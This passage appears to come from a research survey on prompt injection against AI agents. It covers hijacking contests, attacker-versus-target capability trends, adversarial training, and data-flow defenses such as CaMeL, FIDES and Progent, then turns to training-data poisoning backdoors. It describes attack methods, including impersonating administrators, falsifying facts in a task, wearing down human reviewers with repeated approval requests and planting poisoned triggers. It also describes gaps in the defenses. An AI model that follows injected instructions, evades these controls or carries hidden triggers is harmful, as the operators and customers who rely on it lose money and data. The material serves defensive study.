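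Dziemian and colleagues measured the uneven transfer that CAISI described by replaying 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks in the sample that had hijacked Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had hijacked Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest models to hijack, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

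Forty-four attacks is a small sample. Contestants also often took an idea that had worked on one model and tried it on the next, so the results exaggerate how well attacks transfer by themselves.

Attacks were in some ways easier in the contest than they would be in practice, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, contestants had only one message and could not follow up, which made attacking harder. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Reasoning may help models resist slightly, since the replayed attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without.

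The contest's attacks rarely work on newer models. When replayed, they worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4, put the figure below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. When Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried the contest's human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked. But a collection of old attacks is a static test, however hard those attacks were to find, and what happened with Meta SecAlign is a reason not to read too much into such tests.

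### The same models against a stronger attacker

In the DeepMind experiment on attacker capability, published in November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether models that now score well still fall to attacks nobody has tried before. The table gives the resistance rate, in percent, for every pairing in their main experiment. Each column names the model that powered the attacker. The attacker had 150 tries at each scenario, except in the last column, where it had 320.

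| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
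| Mean | 42.1 | 42.1 | 38.7 | 23.1 | 12.3 |

With only 100 scenarios, a measured resistance of 34% could easily be nine points too high or too low, so the three Flash attackers are hard to tell apart. The step up from them to Argon is far too large to be chance.

Gemini 4 Argon withstood all three Flash attackers in every scenario. In a separate set of runs, attackers running on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 succeeded against it in only about 3% of scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon was not close to immune only when they tested it against an attacker as capable as Argon itself. A model's resistance to today's attackers can therefore be a poor guide to its resistance to next year's.

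The three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted the strongest attacker in at most 5% of scenarios and barely resisted the weakest one either. All three do well on standard tests of ability, and companies often choose open-weight models to run narrow systems on their own machines.

In the main experiment, the attackers started with a stock of approaches from earlier tests but treated every scenario as a fresh problem. Removing the stock made the weaker attacker much less effective: Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to attacks by its own model rose from 73% to 91%. It made almost no difference to Argon. But when Argon could also carry lessons from each success into later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance fell to 5%. A fleet that uses one model for a hundred different jobs is in roughly the same position as those hundred scenarios, so the first hijacking makes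 the others easier.

Hiding the target's reasoning from the attacker made the target more likely to resist. Against an attacker running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon resisted in 92% of scenarios when the attacker could read its reasoning and in all scenarios when the attacker could not. Operators can easily take this precaution, since they rarely have a good reason to show strangers an agent's reasoning.

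The artificial scenarios, harmless goals and missing outside defenses probably affect the results a great deal. A model might follow instructions in a stranger's text to record somebody's blood pressure but refuse to send that stranger a password. In a smaller test, with Google's usual defenses switched on and openly malicious goals taken from AgentDojo, an attacker running on GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of 80 scenarios. The same attacker had succeeded about 89% of the time in the harmless scenarios without those defenses. But it had 25 tries at each scenario in the smaller test and 150 in the other, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the defenses.

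Kurakin and colleagues justify their choice of harmless goals by arguing that an attacker can assemble a harmful result from innocent-looking steps. For example, encrypting files and deleting old copies are both routine, but together they can amount to a ransomware attack. They conclude that defenders should not rely on hardening alone. Designs such as CaMeL, which restrict what an agent can do after reading untrusted text, are meant to make security depend less on the model's judgment.

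### How far the gap in capability predicts success

A much larger experiment, on older models, came closer to establishing a general relation between capability and success, although it concerned jailbreaks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The researchers measured general ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They removed the attackers' safety training beforehand so that none would refuse to take part. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 tries got the target to produce the harmful material.

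Averaged over targets, success rose almost in a straight line with the attacker's exam score. For any one target, it followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two scores. Write logit(*x*) for log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If *a* and *t* are the scores of attacker and target, the typical curve was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79.

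For two equally able models, this gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 80% should succeed about 71% of the time against a target that scores 60%. With the roles reversed, the rate falls to about 8%.

Panfilov and colleagues concluded that human attackers should find new models harder and harder to break, which is hopeful for the developers of those models. The same curve is discouraging for a narrow system. The retailer may keep one small model in service for years because it does the job, and the gap widens in the attacker's favor each time someone releases a better model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise operators to retest the systems they already run whenever a much stronger open model appears.

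Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models from Meta, did not fit the curve. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. The later Llama models they tested fit the curve.

It is less clear which abilities make a good attacker. In this experiment, attackers' success correlated most strongly with their exam scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy, and less strongly with their scores in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasiveness matters most. Kurakin and colleagues instead suspect a link with hacking skill. Both explanations rest on correlations among models that tend to be good or bad at everything, so neither is conclusive. The kind of attack may also matter, since a jailbreak involves arguing with the model, while an injection can be disguised as a routine part of its work.

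Reasoning also seems to help attackers. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models try to talk nine other models into answering 70 harmful requests. The researchers wrote one set of instructions, then left the attackers to plan and run the conversations. The reported success rate of 97% counts the requests for which at least one attacker got a fully harmful answer from at least one target (68 of the 70). Individual targets ranged from Claude 4 Sonnet, which gave such answers to 3% of the requests, to DeepSeek-V3, which gave them to 90%.

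When a model without step-by-step reasoning played the attacker, only 4 of 900 replies were fully harmful. But reasoning alone was not enough, as one of the four reasoning models, Qwen3 235B, mostly failed because it kept explaining its tactics to the target. Hagendorff and colleagues also found that adding a fixed safety reminder to every incoming message stopped nearly all the attacks in a small trial. However, the attacker did not try to get around the reminder, and a similar defense, Prompt Sandwiching, did badly as soon as attackers adapted to it.

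### Training against an attacker that learns

If a model learns too little from fixed collections of attacks, the natural remedy is to train it against an attacker that improves along with it. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI, using about as much computing as the company uses for a late training stage of its main models. They describe this as the largest scale yet published for safety training. Their attacker, GPT-Red, earned a reward for each valid hijacking. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting and finishing the user's task, since otherwise a defender could score well by refusing to do anything.

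In scenarios from the public contest, GPT-Red found working attacks more often than the human contestants had. It also hijacked a real narrow system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another expensive item for sale at the same price, and cancel someone else's order. The attack on the real machine depended on GPT-Red falsely claiming to be a trusted administrator. However persuasive its messages were, software that checked the sender's identity before changing a price would have stopped the attack.

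OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a new exercise based on the contest, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6, a lower rate than for any earlier model in the comparison. On harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks or kinds of task not included in the training, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the time. The tests did not include OpenAI's other safeguards. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

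The Go experiments suggest caution about these numbers, because the final defender there also did well against the attackers it had trained with and then lost to a new one. GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6 and also supplied most of the tests, so an attacker that had no part in the training would be a better check. The results that Schneier reproduced may be closer to such a check. In them, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about a fifth of the time within fifteen attempts.

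This method also seems more promising than the Go arms race. Go programs usually practice against copies of themselves, and when Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker against a single defender, it likewise settled on a narrow set of tricks. With many different defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses, which gave OpenAI a wider range of attacks to train on. It is not known whether that range is wide enough.

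A smaller project with the same basic idea gave weaker protection against a kind of attack that its training had not concentrated on. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other to prevent jailbreaks, concentrating on attacks written in readable language. The training cut the success rates of two standard adaptive attacks of that kind from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. A third attack, which adds machine-made strings that look like gibberish, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%.

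### Whether robustness comes from capability or from training

Buying the most capable model available may not protect a retailer from hijacking. Dziemian and colleagues compared the contest's results with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, with a correlation of −0.31, but with only 13 models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

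Among models from the same developer, the larger one usually resists hijacking better. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the mid-sized Sonnet and 1.3% against the small Haiku. This looks like an effect of capability, but the developer may also have trained the models differently, and outsiders can't separate the two effects.

The jailbreak experiments give stronger evidence that capability matters, since Panfilov and colleagues found that a target's exam score predicted its resistance well once they excluded the four Llama models. Resisting the two kinds of attack may require different things. To refuse a jailbreak, a model has to recognize that a request is harmful, and a more capable model is likely to be better at that. The blood pressure record is harmless, so a model can refuse to write it only by keeping track of who asked. GLM-5.3 came second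 among the five models on the hacking test but resisted almost none of these instructions.

Experiments by Wallace and colleagues provide direct evidence that training can make a model more resistant to hijacking. They trained copies of the same small model against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could refine its attempts, or an attacker that kept learning. Training against the attacker that kept learning produced the most robust defender, and capability cannot explain the difference because every copy started from the same model. They also report that on attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 resisted 5% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 96%. GPT-5.6 is also more capable, but general ability alone probably does not explain such a large improvement on one specific weakness.

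Training therefore seems to matter more than capability for resisting injection, and a general benchmark score is a poor guide to which model to trust with a payment key. A defense's name is not a much better guide. Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was built specifically to resist injection, was one of the open-weight models in the contest, and Dziemian and colleagues found that group generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families.

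Heavy training can also make a model less useful. The Llama 2 models that resisted stronger attackers so well were known for refusing harmless requests. A coding assistant can distrust any instruction it finds in a file and still be useful, but a refund agent mostly reads requests for money from strangers, and it has to approve the honest ones.

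## Experiments on controls placed outside the model

A refund agent that sometimes obeys strangers can still be safe to run if the software around it blocks harmful requests. A *control outside the model* is a rule that ordinary software enforces, so it holds even when an attacker has fooled the model. The $50 cap on refunds is a simple example, which works because the retailer knows in advance which payments are too large. But many agents get a different task each time, and an action that is right for one task may be harmful in another. So since 2025, researchers have built controls that determine what the agent may do in each task.

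### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text out of the plan

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, grew out of the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. He explains both in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the Dual LLM pattern, a planning model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A separate *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads that text and puts its answers into named slots. The planning model can refer to a slot by name without seeing its contents.

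This stops an attacker from changing the plan, but the attacker can still change the data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Anyone who can write in the notes may be able to get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from:

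1. The planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program finds the notes, extracts the address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When a line needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and requires an answer in a set format, such as an email address.
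3. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing its sources and who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their records, so Bob's address counts as coming from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The policy for sending email might allow only recipients whom the user already trusts. If the address fails the check, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

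CaMeL calls these records *capabilities*, though they are closer to labels than to the unforgeable tokens of the same name in older security work.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with CaMeL, against 84% without it. None of the attacks that CaMeL covers succeeded. With CaMeL's extra steps, the agent used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL does not cover attacks that only change what the agent tells its user, and its designers demonstrated two ways secrets could leak indirectly.

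Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he still hasn't fully figured out the permission rules of Amazon's cloud.

CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches the relevant step, so a long task can fail at the end. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. It maps every path the program could take, then tests whether any path breaks a rule. For the refund agent, a rule might forbid payment until the software has matched the sender to the order. If a path breaks the rule, the planning model gets that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. The method treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules about actual values still need CaMeL's checks while the program runs.

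### Labels in FIDES and permissions in Progent

Microsoft's FIDES also separates the planning model from untrusted text, but its planning model can choose each step as it goes. FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. Anything that combines several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people on every list may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document, and Ben, Cy and Di may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a summary of both.

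FIDES then enforces two main policies. The agent may take an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send information only to people whom the labels allow to read it. Under the first policy, as with Biba's integrity levels, reading a single untrusted email would stop an ordinary agent from taking important actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted data in variables, much as the Dual LLM pattern does.

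When the planning model needs information about a variable's contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to, say, yes or no. For example, it can check whether an email contains a meeting request without reading the email. An attacker can influence the answer but can hardly fit an instruction into it, so a policy may reasonably accept it. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their main test because few of AgentDojo's tasks needed it.

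In that test, with GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, the benchmark counted three successful attacks, which Costa and colleagues judged harmless or miscounted.

This protection lowered the share of tasks completed from about 84% for the unprotected agent to about 50% for FIDES, averaged over AgentDojo's four kinds of work. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was under the same policies and completed about 42%. OpenAI's o1, a better model than GPT-4o, handled the hidden variables more skillfully and raised completion on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Some of the lost tasks were ones that the policies are meant to block, such as making a payment according to instructions in a file.

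The test also gave FIDES better labels than most operators would have. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. That is a fair way to test whether correct labels stop attacks, but a retailer has no list of the attacks it will face and has to guess which fields a stranger could write to.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, with rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. The checkpoint blocks any call that no rule allows, but it doesn't track data. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before it has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the task.

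A fooled model might propose a rule that helps the attacker, so Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to check whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. If they only remove permissions, they take effect immediately, but if they add any, they need approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user. When people reviewed the initial rules and every added permission, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, but if each of 10,000 daily emails led to one change, the retailer's clerks would still have 600 to review each day.

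### What a protected refund agent can still do wrong

Suppose the retailer rebuilds its refund agent to follow CaMeL's design. The planning model works from the retailer's standing instruction to handle refund requests and never reads what customers write. The quarantined model takes an order number from the email and picks a reason from a short list, such as "damaged" or "late". Ordinary software checks that the email came from the customer who placed the order. The interpreter then takes the price and card number from the order record, issues the refund and sends a reply. Under the retailer's policies, the payment tool accepts an amount or card number only from that record.

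If all this software works, an email can't make the agent send money to a new card, refund more than the purchase price or refund somebody else's order. It also can't make the agent forward the customer list, because that step isn't in the plan.

However, the refund still depends on the word "damaged", which comes from the stranger. A customer can lie about a lamp that arrived intact, or trick the quarantined model into choosing "damaged" for an email about a late delivery. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, but this does not help, because a false "yes" is enough to get the refund. The retailer would need evidence that the customer does not control, perhaps from inspecting the returned lamp.

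The reply can also be false. If the quarantined model drafts it freely, hostile text might lead the model to promise money that the retailer doesn't owe. This does little harm if only the attacker reads the reply. But if the model also draws on product reviews, one hostile review could put false statements into replies to many customers. Fixed templates would prevent this but would make replies somewhat less helpful.

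Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) at Amazon measured how well attacks of this kind work. For *Beyond Instruction Override*, they built 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with the task the agent is already doing. In one, a marketplace asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the order record. The record supports a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence with a false reason for paying $1,074.99, such as a policy of adding repair costs.

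Across five models, these attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs without a defense and 15.4% with a defense that checked tool calls against a policy. The policy made little difference because the task requires a refund anyway, and only the amount is wrong. With a defense that detects and removes injected instructions, 2.4% of attacks succeeded when the attacker demanded an outcome and 12.1% when the attacker made a false statement about the facts.

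The retailer's rebuilt agent would not issue the inflated refund, because its payment tool ignores any amount in the email. But the retailer has to write such a rule for every decision that a stranger might try to influence. As Zhang and colleagues point out, CaMeL and FIDES do not themselves verify that the information their policies let through is true.

### Sandboxes, design patterns and the Rule of Two

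Few operators will rebuild all their agents in this way, but some simpler measures give part of the protection. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can use. The retailer could let the refund agent connect only to the order database, the payment service and the mail server. A hijacked agent then couldn't send customers' records straight to an attacker's website.

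*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandboxed agent can still leak sensitive data if it is allowed to send email, because an injected instruction can get it to put the data in a plausible message. A sandbox controls which connections the agent can make, while CaMeL also checks where the data in each message came from. An operator could sensibly use both.

Other measures concern how to divide up the work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) collects several arrangements that, much like Biba's integrity levels, keep untrusted input from triggering any harmful action. Willison describes one of these, the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. The system then gathers the files marked relevant. An attacker can get a hostile file included but cannot use it to affect what happens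 to the others.

According to the paper on design patterns, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The outlook is better for a fleet of narrow systems, because a system that only sorts files or fills in forms loses little usefulness when its operator prevents it from doing anything else.

Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is easier to apply. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. The refund agent has all three, since it reads strangers' mail, looks up orders and makes payments.

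The retailer could split the job so that one agent reads the mail and fills in a form, and another reads the form and issues the refund. This helps only if software restricts what the form can contain, because otherwise the attacker's instructions can reach the second agent through the form. The rule also allows combinations that can do harm. For example, an agent with no private data could read a hostile web page and then publish something false.

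A human reviewer may not stop a hijacked model that can keep asking for approval. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* simulates a reviewer who at first catches 90% of harmful requests and gradually tires. With no other control in place, the model got a severe action approved in every simulated episode. Even when the reviewer never tired, it succeeded in 93% of episodes. The reviewer's error rates are assumed, but repeated requests give any fallible reviewer more chances to make a mistake. The paper suggests that the software automatically refuse further requests after a set number.

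### The warning about static tests

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a comparison of seven designs, sorting them by older security ideas such as the reference monitor, integrity levels and least privilege. The table gives the main parts of their classification.

| Design | Main idea | What makes the final decision | Protects secrets | Can be added to an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
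| Dual LLM | Separate the planner from untrusted text | Ordinary software | Partly | No |
| CaMeL | Record the source and permitted readers of every value | Ordinary software | Yes | No |
| FIDES | Label data for trust and secrecy | Ordinary software | Yes | No |
| Progent | Least privilege for every tool call | Ordinary software, with rules by a language model | Partly | Yes |
| Conseca | Write a policy for each request from trusted information | Ordinary software | Partly | No |
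| RTBAS | Label data and screen tool calls | Partly a language model | Yes | Partly |
| FORGE | A reference monitor with logical rules | Ordinary software | Partly | Yes |

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that these designs control actions well but prevent leaks less reliably, especially indirect ones. They also dispute the common belief that such controls are hard to add to agents already in use, since Progent and FORGE need no changes to the agent. Progent checks only the arguments of a tool call, so it cannot determine whether an agent took a payment amount from the order record or from a stranger's email. No software can trace how a model's reasoning produced the amount from its source.

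Their main complaint is that the designers of these systems had tested them mostly on fixed collections of attacks. Twelve other defenses had looked strong in the same kind of test until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. The abstract overstates the problem by describing all the designs as tested only in this way. As the paper acknowledges, Progent's designers had tried adaptive attacks on the model that writes its rules, and success rates had stayed at or below about 4%. But there was no independent test of all the designs against the same attacks by someone who knew how the designs worked.

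Narisetty and colleagues then ran a small test of this kind on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with only 7 billion parameters, both to run the agent and to write the rules. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack designed to make the rule-writing model grant extra permissions succeeded in 2.6%.

The adaptive attack may have been too weak to reveal much. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as a routine step made the agent less inclined to perform it. In one of the three groups of tasks, no attack worked even without Progent. Using Progent with rules written by a small model reduced the share of tasks completed from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

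### Whether an enforced rule survives an attacker who adapts

A larger adaptive test supports the defenders. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defenses, including filters, reminders in the prompt and controls outside the model. In each of six rounds, the attacker learned only how often its attempt had worked, then used a language model to diagnose the failures and write a better attempt.

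Filters did badly. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks got past PIGuard in 28.0% of cases after the attacker adapted, up from zero. Of the five defenses that had seemed strong on that model, Progent was the only one against which adapting didn't help. CaMeL gave the best protection overall. DRIFT restricts tool calls but also uses a language model to spot suspicious instructions. Attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often after adapting, though in at most 9.0% of cases on the three main models.

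The difference was especially clear when users gave vague requests, such as asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With no defense, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of those cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. Filters help less with vague requests because an attacker can write the hostile item as an ordinary entry on the list. Progent, DRIFT and a newer design called ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request, mostly because their rules did not permit the action the attacker wanted.

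Defenders argue that this is to be expected, because an enforced rule does not depend on an attack's wording. A filter has to recognize the attack, so rewording can defeat it. CaMeL's interpreter only has to find that an address came from the meeting notes, which is true however the attacker words them. Ma and colleagues accept this argument for CaMeL and ROPE, as long as both systems have correct policies.

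*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests the same argument with a system called CoDA, which fixes a policy before the agent reads anything hostile and enforces it while the model generates its output. An attacker who knows the policy can still steer the agent among permitted actions, but cannot make it take a forbidden one. In the main test, adaptive attacks never succeeded against CoDA. When a language model chose the policy, they succeeded in around 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the other three groups.

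The argument is convincing for actions that a sound rule forbids. It does not extend to permitted actions, or to rules that a language model writes after reading a stranger's text. The attackers in these tests also had fewer chances than a capable agent might have. Ma and colleagues allowed six rewrites by Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas Kurakin and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Argon up to 320 tries against hardened models. A stronger attacker should be no better at getting past CaMeL's address check by rewording an email, but it may be better at finding harmful uses for the actions that the policies allow.

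### How much work the protected agents finish

A defense that blocks attacks is of little use if it also stops the agent from doing its job. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, Progent lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL, the most secure, lowered it the most on four of the five models.

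More open-ended tasks make this worse. On the benchmark in *AgentDyn* (2026), an unprotected GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks while under attack, and every defense sharply reduced that share. Few attacks succeeded, but the defenses also blocked a lot of legitimate work. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of six open-ended tasks from AgentDojo, while DRIFT completed 17.8%. DRIFT's designers chose the tasks, but the result makes sense because CaMeL writes its plan before it reads the text that would show what needs doing.

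Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses on tasks where the agent has to act on what it finds, and none combined strong security, useful work and speed. Controls on actions could triple the cost of running the agent, and some achieved their security by refusing early.

These problems affect a narrow system less because its job changes little. The retailer can write the refund agent's plan and policies once and use them for every email. Tracking data across a fleet is harder. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that dividing work among more agents keeps restrictive labels from spreading as far, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents that can all message one another have 45 connections, while a thousand have almost 500,000. A retailer can avoid most of that growth by letting each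 agent message only the few others it needs.

### When the enforcing software has flaws

All these guarantees depend on software that people wrote, and small errors in it can matter a great deal. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* compares four versions of a checkpoint for tool calls, using 33 variants of forbidden calls that would do real harm if allowed. A simple list of permitted tools let 27 through. Basic checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. The strictest version, which granted only the permissions each task needed, let one through.

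In simulations, the basic and careful checks performed equally well until the attacker began to vary the arguments, so a retailer that tested only with ordinary attacks would not know which kind it had. False content in permitted actions, such as an untrue report or a phishing link in an authorized email, still got past the strictest version. Tighter checks on arguments cannot prevent this.

Policies can also have gaps. *APPA* (2026) describes a test that used FIDES's mechanisms in Microsoft's software for building agents. The testers had written a policy that did not cover information passing from the agent's memory to its user, so 103 of 150 attacks on the memory succeeded under the harsher test conditions. An operator could easily make the same mistake. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled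 data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

More detailed rules leave more room for such mistakes. *SPA* (2026) points out that systems with a separate policy for each tool are only as secure as those policies are correct and complete. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern about Progent and adds that hostile text may lead Progent to loosen its own rules. Progent's solver can detect such a change, but this gives no protection if the operator automatically approves every change.

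Some tools are too flexible for rules of this kind to help much. A command line can do almost anything on a machine, so rules loose enough for useful work probably leave an attacker plenty of options. A payment tool that accepts only an order number is much easier to secure. *INFUSE* (2026) tested versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted to agents that use a command line, and neither clearly reduced successful attacks. The results apply only to those adaptations, which did not reproduce all of CaMeL.

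Operators can test the enforcing software for flaws or try to prove that certain flaws are absent. *Formal verification* means writing a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property, in a form that another program can check. This used to be too slow for most software. For example, the proofs for the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years.

AI is making formal software verification much faster. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Defenders can therefore use the same kind of ability that helps an attacking agent find flaws, and a completed proof rules out a whole class of flaws under its stated conditions.

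Those conditions are narrow. One of the results concerns test programs that are built from a library for RISC-V chips and are single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time. It proves that they cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This guarantee is valuable because memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory, are a common way to break into software. But it does not cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or mistakes that involve no memory error.

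The retailer would need a separate proof that its payment software checks the $50 cap before every payment. It would first have to define that property precisely, including whether the cap applies to each payment or each order. If it applies to each payment, an attacker could collect three $40 refunds for the same lamp without exceeding the cap.

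## Experiments on tampered models and fine-tuning services

In the attacks described so far, the model worked as its developer intended until it read something hostile. An outsider could also alter the model before the retailer installs it. The outsider might then need to send only an ordinary-looking email containing a prearranged trigger, and a filter that looks for hostile instructions would find none in it.

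### Where an outsider could alter a model

Suppose the retailer downloads an open-weight model for its refund agent. The model's developer first trained it on a huge amount of text, much of it from public websites that strangers can edit, and then on examples of good answers, some possibly written by outside contractors. After the release, other people published variants that they had trained further, merged with other models, or compressed to run on cheaper machines. The retailer picks one of these variants, trains it a little more on old customer mail, and perhaps compresses it again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats every such transformation as a point where someone could insert hidden behavior or unsafe code.

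An attacker who tampers early in a model's development can reach more systems. Poisoned web text can affect every model that trains on it, while poisoned customer mail affects only the retailer's own agent. But early tampering has to survive all the later training. A popular base model is probably the most valuable target. Companies reuse models from public repositories because training one is expensive, as AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) points out, so one trigger may work on every system built on an altered base model.

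Nobody has publicly confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. Perhaps nobody has planted one, or nobody has found it. Researchers have therefore learned about such backdoors almost entirely from models they tampered with themselves.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%, as researchers had assumed. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so a successfully poisoned model would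 produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made almost no difference. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

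Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. The researchers got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

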